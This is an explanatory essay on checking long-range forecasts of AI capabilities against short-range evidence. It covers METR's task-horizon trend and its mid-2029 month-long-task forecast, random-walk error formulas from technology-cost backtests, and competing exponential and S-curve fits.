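# Testing long-range forecasts of AI capabilities with short-range evidence

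## What is being forecast, and over what distance

A forecast of AI capabilities is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do at some later date. Researchers make such forecasts by surveying experts, running prediction markets, modelling how much computing power developers will have, and extending measured trends. Many of these forecasts reach years or decades ahead, but the record behind them often begins only around 2019, and hardly any of the longer ones have reached their target dates. Anyone judging a long forecast therefore has to rely on evidence from a much shorter period.

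METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published one of the best-known long-range forecasts of AI capabilities on 19 March 2025. Its post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* predicted that the leading AI systems would be able to carry out month-long projects on their own by the end of the decade if the trend of the previous six years continued. In the full paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) count a month as 167 working hours. Their central estimate for the first AI that can complete software tasks of that length, with a 50% success rate, is mid-2029. They chose a month partly because new employees start to be worth their pay after about that long, so an AI at this level might be able to learn the background to a job as a new hire does. The paper gives two slightly different ranges for the date, mid-2028 to mid-2031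 in the introduction and an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 in the discussion. If the faster pace of 2024 and early 2025 persists, the date moves up to 2027 or earlier.

The *data span* of this forecast is the length of the observed record, about six years from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to o3 in April 2025. METR added o3 shortly after the first announcement, which makes little difference here. The *forecast horizon* is the time between making a forecast and the date it is for. From March 2025 to mid-2029 is a little over four years, about two-thirds of the data span. But METR fixed the capability and forecast the date, so the forecast horizon is uncertain. It is just over three years if the milestone arrives in mid-2028 and just over six if it arrives in mid-2031.

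*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that fixes the date and predicts the capability. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the length of the software tasks that the best model at the end of that year would complete half the time. Her numbers illustrate most of the subject's vocabulary.

*Extrapolation* means extending a trend beyond the data. In METR's measurements, the leading model had reached a task length of about five hours, and task lengths had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so the trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. A *point forecast* is a single number, such as Cotra's median of 24 hours. She went above the trend because recent growth might have been faster than the long-run rate. A *forecast distribution* spreads probability over the possible outcomes. Cotra put a 20% chance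 on a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance on one above about 40 hours.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. It can't be judged from a single forecast. If a well-calibrated forecaster gave a hundred ranges like Cotra's 15 to 40 hours, each with a stated 60% chance of containing the outcome, about sixty would contain it. A *baseline* is a simple rule that a forecaster must beat to show skill. Here, a "no change" rule would have given a forecast of five hours, and a "trend continues" rule just under 20. If the year were to end at 21 hours, the trend rule would have been closer than Cotra's median.

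### Doubling times and logarithmic scales

GPT-2 could complete tasks of about two seconds half the time, and o3 tasks of about 110 minutes. On an ordinary chart tall enough for o3, the early models all lie flat along the bottom. A logarithmic scale gives equal room to equal multiples, so that the step from one minute to two is as high as the step from one hour to two, and anything that doubles at a steady rate becomes a straight line. If *h*₀ is the starting value and *D* the doubling time, then after a time *t*

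*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ · 2^(*t*/*D*), or equivalently log₂ *h*(*t*) = log₂ *h*₀ + *t*/*D*.

The time needed to get from *h*₀ to a target *H* is *D* · log₂(*H*/*h*₀), the number of doublings multiplied by the length of each.

Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to the logarithm of task length against each model's release date. They found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 (later estimates for recent years are shorter). The 2029 date follows roughly from this rate. An increase from 110 minutes to 167 hours is a factor of 91, or about 6.5 doublings, which take 3.7 years at 207 days each. Counting from April 2025, that gives the end of 2028. The published estimate is some months later because o3 was above the fitted line. A line that reaches 167 hours in mid-2029 at this rate would have been at only about one hour when o3 appeared.

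The same arithmetic explains why METR was not very concerned about the absolute accuracy of its measurements. If every task length were wrong by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings, the whole line would shift by a little under two years, but its slope would not change. This holds only if the error is the same for every model. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors passes on a colleague's worry that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. If METR has misjudged the length of long tasks in particular, the error tilts the line at its recent end, where extrapolation is most sensitive.

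### How METR obtains a task horizon

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Task horizon* is a better term, because "time horizon" is easily confused with the forecast horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare models.

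The original version used about 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps of software work that took one to 30 seconds, 97 were software tasks that took one minute to 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. METR first paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and timed them. It collected more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. It defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow worker than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks it had no human times and used researchers' estimates.

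Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure, using a threshold based on human performance where a task had a graded score. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR described the decline for each model with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1:

*p*(success) = σ(β · (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

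Here *t* is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls with task length, and *h* is the number METR is estimating. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% task horizon.

The curve also gives success rates at other task lengths. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% task horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If a model has a 50% horizon of 110 minutes and the ratio is five, its curve passes through 80% at 22 minutes and, by symmetry, through 20% at a little over nine hours. At 167 hours, the curve gives a success rate of about 2%, though the task set had no tasks of that length.

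A model can complete some tasks longer than its task horizon. o3, with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, completed several tasks of more than four hours. Readers often take the horizon for the longest task a model can complete, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it that way in one place before setting out the regression. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long an AI can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% describes success across tasks of a given length, and success rates on individual tasks can differ widely. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had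 mixed results on the rest.

METR's task lengths are based on professionals who came to each task without prior knowledge of the project, as a freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues tried some of METR's own software issues on contractors, the contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A "month-long" task in the 2029 forecast therefore takes a capable newcomer a month, but might take someone who knows the system only a few days. The forecast is also about software tasks. According to METR's January note, task horizons are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves viewing a screen and operating a computer.

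A task horizon measures the difficulty of work in hours of human labour, while a forecast horizon is a length of calendar time. Each of the two forecasts above has both.

| | Kwa and colleagues | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Data span | 2019 to early 2025 | 2019 to the end of 2025 |
| Forecast made | March 2025 | January 2026 |
| Comes due | mid-2029 (central estimate) | end of 2026 |
| Forecast horizon | a little over 4 years | 11½ months |
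| Task horizon in the forecast | 167 hours | 24 hours (median) |

Forecasters also use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one general score and is produced by the research group Epoch AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rule of thumb that, among the models METR had measured, an increase of about five ECI points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% task horizon. Naam then criticises this rule as a guide to real work.

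### Two meanings of "short-horizon test"

Because "horizon" has these two uses, "short-horizon test" can mean either checking a forecast that comes due soon, such as Cotra's, or a benchmark made of short tasks, such as METR's single steps of a few seconds. From here on, *short-range test* means a comparison of forecasts with outcomes that are known within months or a few years, whatever the length of the tasks.

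Benchmarks of short tasks still matter because forecasters use them to predict performance on long tasks. The tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A month of work is about twenty times that. The 2029 forecast therefore extrapolates in both calendar time and task length, and a model could reach the level METR's curve predicts for 2029 and still be unable to do a month's work.

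That possibility is worth taking seriously because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most month-long jobs involve other people. METR concedes in its January note that, without any tasks involving repeated exchanges with a human, there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job unsupervised or would need a manager's usual feedback. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, with features such as a changing environment or limited resources, but improved at a similar rate as on other tasks. This gives some reassurance about the slope of the trend, though these tasks were still much tidier and shorter than a month of ordinary employment.

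Records of actual work inside AI companies have since given a less favorable comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam calculates from such data that models reach 80% success on real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, about 33 and 41 times shorter than the ECI rule of thumb would suggest. His OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Part of the gap may also come from a difference in units, if the companies' task lengths reflect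 how long people who know the code would take, but a factor of five to 18 would not close all of it.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the new set includes far longer and more open-ended tasks, and METR staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful.

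### Why the long forecasts are the hard ones to check

The people who most need forecasts need long-range ones. A government that wants safeguards or trained staff in place by the time AI can do a month of software work has to start years earlier. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to assess calibration, and that the uncertainty may not be resolved before the decisions that depend on it have to be made. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, a forecast horizon of 24 years. That date was 13 years earlier than the median in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116, which is probably too late for any of the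 respondents to see that forecast scored.

Cotra, by contrast, thought within seven weeks that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. By early March, METR had estimated the time horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

A long-range forecast made from a trend also implies short-range ones. The trend line that doubles every 207 days and reaches month-long tasks (167 hours) in mid-2029 passes through about eight hours at the end of 2026, which can be checked now. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account of reporting by The Information, reports that by November 2026 the leading models could complete tasks of about a working week, well past that figure. So the original line ran too low over its first twenty months. Those months are compatible with month-long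 tasks arriving well before 2029, but also with a burst of fast progress that fades and leaves the old date about right.

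## How forecast error grows with distance from the data

That early miss is surprising only if it is larger than the error we should expect from a trend forecast after twenty months. Even if a trend never changes, forecasts get worse with distance because the forecaster estimates the slope from noisy data and new noise accumulates after the forecast date. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast the error should grow and tested the answer on the costs of 53 technologies.

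### Two models of a steady trend

Let *y*ₜ be the logarithm, in year *t*, of the quantity of interest, such as a task horizon or the price of a solar panel. A steady exponential trend then adds the same amount μ every year. Real data never do this exactly, and there are two simple ways to add noise:

*y*ₜ = *y*₀ + μ*t* + *e*ₜ (a line with independent noise)

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ (a random walk with drift)

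With independent noise, each year's value deviates from the line by a random amount that doesn't affect later years. In a random walk, the noise enters the change from one year to the next. If progress falls half a doubling short one year, every later value is half a doubling lower than it would otherwise have been. After *t* years the random walk is at *y*₀ + μ*t* + (*n*₁ + … + *n*ₜ), which is the same line plus the sum of all the noise terms so far.

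A record of AI capabilities probably contains both temporary noise and lasting shocks. If a model scores well on a particular set of tasks by luck, its measured task horizon is too high, but the next model's is unaffected. A new training method that every later model uses is a lasting shock.

A fixed trend line and a random walk can look alike over a few years but imply very different forecast errors. Around a fixed line, the noise is no larger in ten years than in one, and only the error from misestimating the slope grows. In a random walk, independent yearly shocks, each with variance *K*², accumulate to a variance of τ*K*² after τ years, so the typical error is *K*√τ even if the forecaster knows the slope perfectly.

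Suppose the values follow the random walk, and a forecaster fits a straight line to seven yearly values by ordinary regression. Neighbouring values share most of their shocks, so they stay close together and the fitted line passes near them. Because the standard formulas assume that deviations from the line are independent, these small deviations produce standard errors that are too small. The true standard error of the slope is about 0.42*K* a year, but the regression would report about 0.15*K*. For a forecast six years ahead, it would report a standard error of about 1.6*K* when the correct figure is about 3.7*K*, so the forecast interval would be less than half as wide as it should be.

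Farmer and Lafond chose the random walk partly because it forecast technology costs more accurately on average, especially in short-range forecasts. They couldn't confirm this choice with a standard statistical test on each series, because most were too short for such tests to work. A six-year record of AI task horizons is shorter than any of those series.

### The formula step by step

A forecaster who believes in a random walk with drift, and who has the last *m* yearly changes, estimates the drift as their average. The values in between cancel, which leaves only the first and the last:

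μ̂ = (*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋ₘ)/*m*.

The forecast for τ years ahead starts from the latest value and adds τ years of average progress, *y*ₜ + μ̂τ. The true value will be *y*ₜ + μτ plus the shocks of the next τ years. Subtracting the forecast from the true value gives

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (*n*ₜ₊₁ + … + *n*ₜ₊τ).

The estimate μ̂ averages *m* independent shocks, so its variance is *K*²/*m*. The forecast multiplies any mistake in it by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ² and makes it τ²*K*²/*m*. The future shocks contribute τ*K*². Since past and future shocks are independent, the two variances add:

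expected squared error = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*).

In practice the forecaster doesn't know *K* either, and has to estimate it from the same *m* changes. An estimate from so few changes is sometimes much too small by luck, which makes the error look huge in comparison. Allowing for this gives Farmer and Lafond's result for the expected squared error in units of the estimated yearly noise:

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*).

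The factor in front is 2 for five changes, 1.67 for six and 1.07 for 33. It has no finite value for three changes, which are too few to estimate how noisy a series is.

Inside the bracket, τ is the accumulated noise and τ²/*m* is the error in the estimated trend. The trend error is τ/*m* times the accumulated noise, so it is smaller when the forecast horizon τ is shorter than the data span *m*, equal when τ = *m*, and larger beyond that. The typical error grows roughly with the square root of τ at short distances and roughly in proportion to τ at long distances.

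With six yearly changes and a forecast horizon of three years, the bracket is 3 + 9/6 = 4.5. Multiplying by 5/3 gives 7.5, whose square root is 2.7. This is the *root-mean-square error*, a typical size of error that gives extra weight to large misses. The table converts it to doublings by taking the yearly noise to be half a doubling, which is only an illustration. For a trend with METR's doubling time of 207 days, or 1.76 doublings a year, that much noise would put progress in most years between about 1.3 and 2.3 doublings.

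| Forecast horizon | Accumulated noise (τ) | Trend error (τ²/6) | Root-mean-square error, in units of yearly noise | In doublings | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.17 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 3 years | 3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 6 years | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| 12 years | 12 | 24 | 7.7 | 3.9 | 15 |

At one doubling every 207 days, an error of 0.7 doublings is about five months of progress, and an error of 3.9 doublings is a little over two years. As a share of the forecast progress, the error falls from about 40% at one year to 18% at twelve. It can't fall below about 15% in this example, because the error caused by a wrong slope grows in proportion to the forecast progress.

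More frequent measurements don't reduce the error in the estimated trend, because the estimated drift depends only on the first and last values. Over six years, 24 quarterly changes leave the same error in the trend as six yearly ones. They do give a better estimate of the noise, which lowers the factor in front from 1.67 to about 1.10. Dozens of model releases between 2019 and 2025 therefore still provide only a six-year record for estimating a trend of this kind.

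Replacing calendar time with a measure of effort doesn't necessarily make forecasts more accurate either. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) derived the corresponding error formula for forecasts that tie a technology's cost to its cumulative production. If production has grown at a constant rate and continues to do so, the expected error is the same as for the time trend. The link between production and cost is easier to estimate only when production has grown unevenly. The same would be true of a projection that ties AI capabilities to computing power, if developers had increased computing power at a steady rate.

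### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Most of Farmer and Lafond's data came from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database and covered chemicals, energy, computer hardware, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing. Their backtest moved through each record year by year, fitting the random walk to the previous five changes and forecasting the cost in every later year with data, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They kept the fitting window short so that they could make more forecasts. To compare technologies as different as milk and transistors, they divided each error by the yearly noise in its fitting window.

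The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to *autocorrelation*, a tendency for good and bad years to come in runs. They let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year, so a shock *v* moves the cost by *v* in the first year and by θ*v* in the second, a lasting change of (1 + θ)*v*. Over long periods this raises the squared error by a factor of up to (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), or 1.9 when θ = 0.63, compared with independent shocks that cause the same year-to-year variation.

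The corrected version matched the average size of the errors well at almost every distance up to 20 years, though at one and two years the actual errors were still somewhat larger than predicted. It also matched the spread of the errors. But Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 for θ because it made the errors match. When they estimated θ directly from the cost records, they got an average of about 0.25, and they could reject that value as an explanation of the forecast errors. The extra autocorrelation may reflect something else, such as improvement rates that changed during the record. Farmer and Lafond concluded that they could not tell whether the model was correctly specified. The backtest supports the growth of error with distance and indicates that the version with independent shocks gives intervals that are too narrow by a factor of about 1.4.

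Longer fitting windows reduced the errors, up to the longest window Farmer and Lafond tried in their main comparison, which was 16 changes. This is expected if the underlying rates of improvement were fairly stable, since otherwise adding older data would eventually increase the errors. At long distances, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, but this tendency was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead, and the evidence beyond that comes from fewer technologies.

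These results come from a favourable sample. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including crude oil, motor fuel and nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the middle of one of those records would not have known to leave it out. Nuclear power is the most awkward omission because, according to Farmer and Lafond, US forecasts of its cost were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. The backtest therefore covers only technologies that turned out to improve, which are safer to forecast than technologies that people expect to improve.

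Even when the error is estimated correctly, it can be too large for the forecast to be useful. Solar panel prices fell by about 10% a year, with yearly noise of 15%. For a 20-year forecast from five yearly changes, the corrected formula gives a typical error of about a factor of seven in either direction, as large as the expected fall in price. The 33 yearly changes available in 2013 allowed a more informative forecast. Farmer and Lafond used them to estimate that solar panels had only about a 5% chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013.

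The technologies that improved fastest were also the noisiest. Across the sample, a technology's yearly noise was roughly three-quarters of its yearly rate of improvement, and this relationship accounted for 87% of the variation in noise. METR's trend is faster than any of the 53, so applying the pattern to it means extrapolating beyond the sample. Farmer and Lafond's two fitted curves would give yearly noise of about 0.8 or 1.4 doublings, so the half a doubling used in the table may be too low for AI.

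### Forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead in macroeconomics

Economic records are long enough to test forecasts over decades, and the choice between the two kinds of noise can matter more in these tests than any refinement of the trend. Lunsford and West tested forecasts on 136 series from up to 18 countries, most of them beginning in the 1870s, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2024). They fitted six models to at least 48 years of data at a time and forecast the average value over the following 10, 25 and 50 years, giving each forecast an interval that should contain the outcome 68% of the time.

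Some of the series, such as interest rates and real exchange rates, drift for decades without a clear tendency to return to an average. Others, such as economic growth and inflation, do tend to return. The table shows the median across series of how often the intervals from two of the models contained the outcome. One is the first model above with a slope of zero, which assumes a fixed average with independent noise around it. The other is a random walk without drift.

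| Type of series | Model | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting | Fixed average, independent noise | 13% | 9% |
| Drifting | Random walk | 70% | 72% |
| Returning to an average | Fixed average, independent noise | 50% | 42% |
| Returning to an average | Random walk | 95% | 98% |

For interest rates and the other drifting series, a forecaster who assumed independent noise would have been wrong about nine times in ten while expecting to be wrong about three times in ten. The random walk did far better because its intervals were typically three times as wide at 10 years and more than six times as wide at 25. But on the series that return to an average, its intervals were so wide that almost nothing could fall outside them. A model in which each year's deviation fades gradually came close to the target on those series, with 70% of outcomes inside its intervals at 10 years and 66%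 at 25.

The random walk was less reliable at 25 years than its median coverage implies. For a quarter of the drifting series, its intervals contained the outcome less than 39% of the time, and for another quarter, more than 84% of the time. At 50 years, Lunsford and West found no model that was well calibrated for either type of series, but they had little data for this test because their records covered only about two non-overlapping 50-year periods. Lunsford and West (2026) report the same conclusion for 10 and 25 years in a later version of the paper with the same title.

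Applying these results to AI trends requires care because Lunsford and West forecast the economy's *growth rate*, not its size. Independent noise in a growth rate makes the level a random walk with drift. Farmer and Lafond's model therefore matches the table's fixed-average rows when the variable is a growth rate. For growth in income per head and in productivity, where one year's growth does little to predict the next year's, that model did about as well as the better models at 10 years. It did worse where growth rates persist, as they do for prices and population. If the pace of AI progress drifts, so that fast years come in long runs, even the random-walk formula gives intervals that are too narrow. Farmer and Lafond point out that squared errors can then grow faster than τ².

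### METR's extrapolation to month-long tasks

Kwa and colleagues' central estimate is that AI will be able to complete month-long (167-hour) software tasks in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. To see how sensitive the date was, they altered their data and the statistical fit in several ways, 10,000 times for each, and recorded when the refitted line reached 167 hours. They drew new random samples of the tasks, the individual attempts and the AI models to allow for the limited number of each. They also varied settings of the fit, such as how much weight to give groups of similar tasks. Finally, they multiplied each task's length by a random factor to imitate the differences between the people they had timed.

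All of these changes affect only the fit to past data. Kwa and colleagues extended the refitted line straight to the target, so their analysis includes no shocks after 2025 and omits the formula's τ term. It also captures only part of the error in the trend. Resampling the models changes the slope, but it treats each model's distance from the line as independent of the others, and this assumption makes a regression overconfident when shocks last. The published confidence interval for the doubling time leaves out even the variation from resampling models. It accounts for the choice of tasks and attempts but treats the set of models as fixed.

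The line's good fit does not help distinguish between the two kinds of noise. Kwa and colleagues report that an exponential curve explains at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of task horizons, which is a reason to prefer it to a linear trend. But an exponential curve would typically explain about 99% of the variation over six years even in a random walk with METR's average growth and yearly noise of half a doubling, because the growth over that period is much larger than the random drift.

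With six yearly changes in the data, a forecast horizon of four and a quarter years and yearly noise of half a doubling, the random-walk formula gives an 80% interval of about two doublings on either side of the forecast. At 207 days per doubling, the interval is a little over two years wide, close to the width Kwa and colleagues published. If the noise is 0.8 doublings a year, the interval is nearly four years wide, and at 1.4 it is more than six. Farmer and Lafond's correction for autocorrelation would widen each interval by about a quarter. A two-year interval is therefore reasonable for a steady trend only if AI progress is much less noisy than its speed would suggest.

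The choice of model also changes the central date. Extrapolating along the fitted line assumes that o3's lead over the line will disappear, while a random walk assumes that it will last. The increase from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes took a little over six years, or 11.7 doublings of about 193 days each. Continuing at that rate from o3 would reach 167 hours in the autumn of 2028, about nine months before the published estimate. Kwa and colleagues calculate that o3's position is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006) and suggest that the trend may have become faster. But a final data point far from the line is much less surprising in a random walk, so o3's position is weaker evidence of faster growth than the p-value implies.

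A change in the slope moves the forecast date far more than a uniform error in task lengths does. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, halving every task horizon delays the forecast date for month-long tasks by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long delays it by 4.8 years. The random factors in the sensitivity analysis are independent from task to task, so they largely cancel and leave the slope almost unchanged. An error that grows or shrinks with task length would not cancel, and so would change the slope.

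Kwa and colleagues encountered what looks like an error of that kind when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems with human estimates of how long each would take. They found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for models from 2024 on METR's own tasks. One likely reason is that the estimates for the easiest problems were too short. Four problems estimated to take less than 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Estimates that were too short would make the weaker models look worse than they were and the trend too steep. METR's own tasks may have introduced an error in the opposite direction. METR timed only successful attempts, and people often failed the longer tasks more than half the time, so those tasks may be harder than their recorded lengths suggest. If so, METR has underestimated the pace of progress.

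Kwa and colleagues say that most of their uncertainty comes from future changes to the trend and from the difference between their tasks and real work, which their sensitivity analysis does not cover. They expect the automation of AI research to speed up progress and limits on computing power to slow it somewhat, but they did not quantify either effect. They also used an exponential curve throughout, although other curves can fit the same data.

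They had little confidence in the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, which points to 2027, because it was based on seven leading models. The formula gives a second reason for caution, since the data span only about a year and a third and the forecast horizon is more than two years. The error in the trend therefore contributes almost twice as much to the forecast error as the accumulated noise does, compared with about 0.7 times as much for the six-year trend. A recent trend may well be closer to the current pace, but its slope is much less certain.

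The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how likely the miss in the first twenty months would be under a steady trend. The original line predicted eight hours for the end of 2026, which is 2.3 doublings below the reported working week of 40 hours. A random walk starting from o3 would have predicted about 14 hours, which is 1.5 doublings too low. If the yearly noise is half a doubling, a steady trend would produce a miss of at least 1.5 doublings, in either direction, about one time in ten. With noise of 0.8 doublings, it would do so more than one time in four.

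## Curves that fit the same past and predict different futures

The random-walk formula allows for noise and for error in the slope, but it assumes that growth stays exponential. AI capabilities could instead follow an S-curve, which starts out nearly exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. Growth could also be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. These curves can fit several years of measurements about equally well but lead to different predictions about whether AI will ever complete a month-long task.

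### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

The most common S-curve is the logistic curve, here with a ceiling *L*:

*S*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀))).

At *t*₀, the *inflection point*, the curve is at half its ceiling, and the amount it gains each year starts to shrink. Long before then, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost identical to the exponential *E*(*t*) = *L* · e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)). Dividing the S-curve by this exponential gives

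*S*/*E* = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀))) = 1 − *S*/*L*.

The percentage by which the S-curve falls below its matching exponential equals the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is only 10% lower. Its growth rate has also fallen by 10%, so a doubling time that began at METR's original 207 days has lengthened to 230.

| Share of ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Gap in doublings | Current doubling time |
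|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.15 | 230 days |
| 25% | 25% | 0.4 | 276 days |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 414 days |
| 75% | 75% | 2 | 828 days |

METR's measurements are too imprecise to show the smaller gaps. In a January note, METR (2026) puts the usual uncertainty in a task horizon at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for recent models. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. An S-curve doesn't fall a factor of two below its exponential until the inflection point, when it is one doubling from its ceiling. The slope is no more informative at first, because a doubling time of 230 days is within METR's original confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

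Combining many models averages out some of the noise, but early models contain almost no information about the ceiling. Suppose two S-curves share the same early exponential, but one has a ceiling of 100 hours and the other 10,000. When the exponential reaches 10 hours, the curves are at 9.1 and 10.0 hours. At 207 days per doubling, the exponential reaches 1,000 hours less than four years later, when the curves are at 91 and 909 hours.

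The newest models matter most for detecting a ceiling, but their task horizons also depend most on how METR analyses the data. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. An S-curve doesn't fall 40% below an exponential with the same early growth until it reaches 40% of its ceiling.

### A plateau forecast from February 2026

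In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues had earlier fitted an S-curve, but its inflection point was far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to the 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (released in November 2025) and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

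They also proposed a model with two components. One is the base ability that a model gets from its size and training data, and the other is its ability to reason through intermediate steps before answering, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. If *d* is the release date, the task horizon is

*h* = γ₁ · *b*(*d*) · (1 + γ₂ · *r*(*d*)),

where *b* is base ability and *r* is reasoning ability, which is zero for models without reasoning training. In the main version, both follow S-curves. The fit put the inflection point for base ability at 21 November 2024 and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026.

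Because the components multiply, rapid growth in one can make up for slower growth in the other. Ge and colleagues proved a simplified version of this for a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component levels off, and it stops growing after the last one does. Sustained exponential growth therefore requires new components. For example, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the airspeed record rose as propellers gave way to turbojets and later engines, each of which improved until it reached its limits. The record stopped at about 3,500 km/h when nobody had enough reason to build a successor. Ge and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to judge whether AI will have another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

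Their table of fit errors appears to favour S-curves strongly. The typical miss below is the square root of the mean squared error, assuming the errors are in squared minutes. If they were in squared hours, even the best curve would typically miss by more than five hours, longer than any task horizon in the data.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss | What the fit optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
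| Simple S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes | Squared error in the task horizon |
| Two-part model, S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes | Probability of the task results |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes | Squared error in the logarithm |
| Two-part model, flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes | Probability of the task results |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes | Probability of the task results |

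Squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the latest models. If a curve gives GPT-2 a task horizon of 20 seconds instead of two, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but the squared error is only 0.09. If it misses GPT-5's two and a quarter hours by 10%, the squared error is about 180, two thousand times as much. On a logarithmic scale, the GPT-2 error would be far larger than the GPT-5 error. METR's exponential had to fit the whole range from seconds to hours, while the simple S-curve could miss the early models by large factors and add almost nothing to its squared error.

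Ge and colleagues say that the comparison isn't rigorous. Only the simple S-curve was fitted by minimising the quantity in the table, which gave it an advantage over every other curve. The two-part model also has more parameters than METR's exponential, which usually reduces the error on the data used for the fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few AI models to set any aside for testing.

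### How the plateau forecast fared

A symmetric S-curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, which for the simple S-curve is in early June 2025. The curve typically misses the data by five minutes, so its value then must have been close to two hours, between o3's 110 minutes in April and GPT-5's two and a quarter hours in August. This implies a ceiling of about four hours.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was at about three times that level. Even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling, and so is the lowest estimate from METR's tests of alternative methods, 5 hours 9 minutes, which used only private tasks and corrected for noise in the task lengths. METR had already published an estimate above the ceiling before the preprint's date of 9 February. That estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though its confidence interval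 included four hours.

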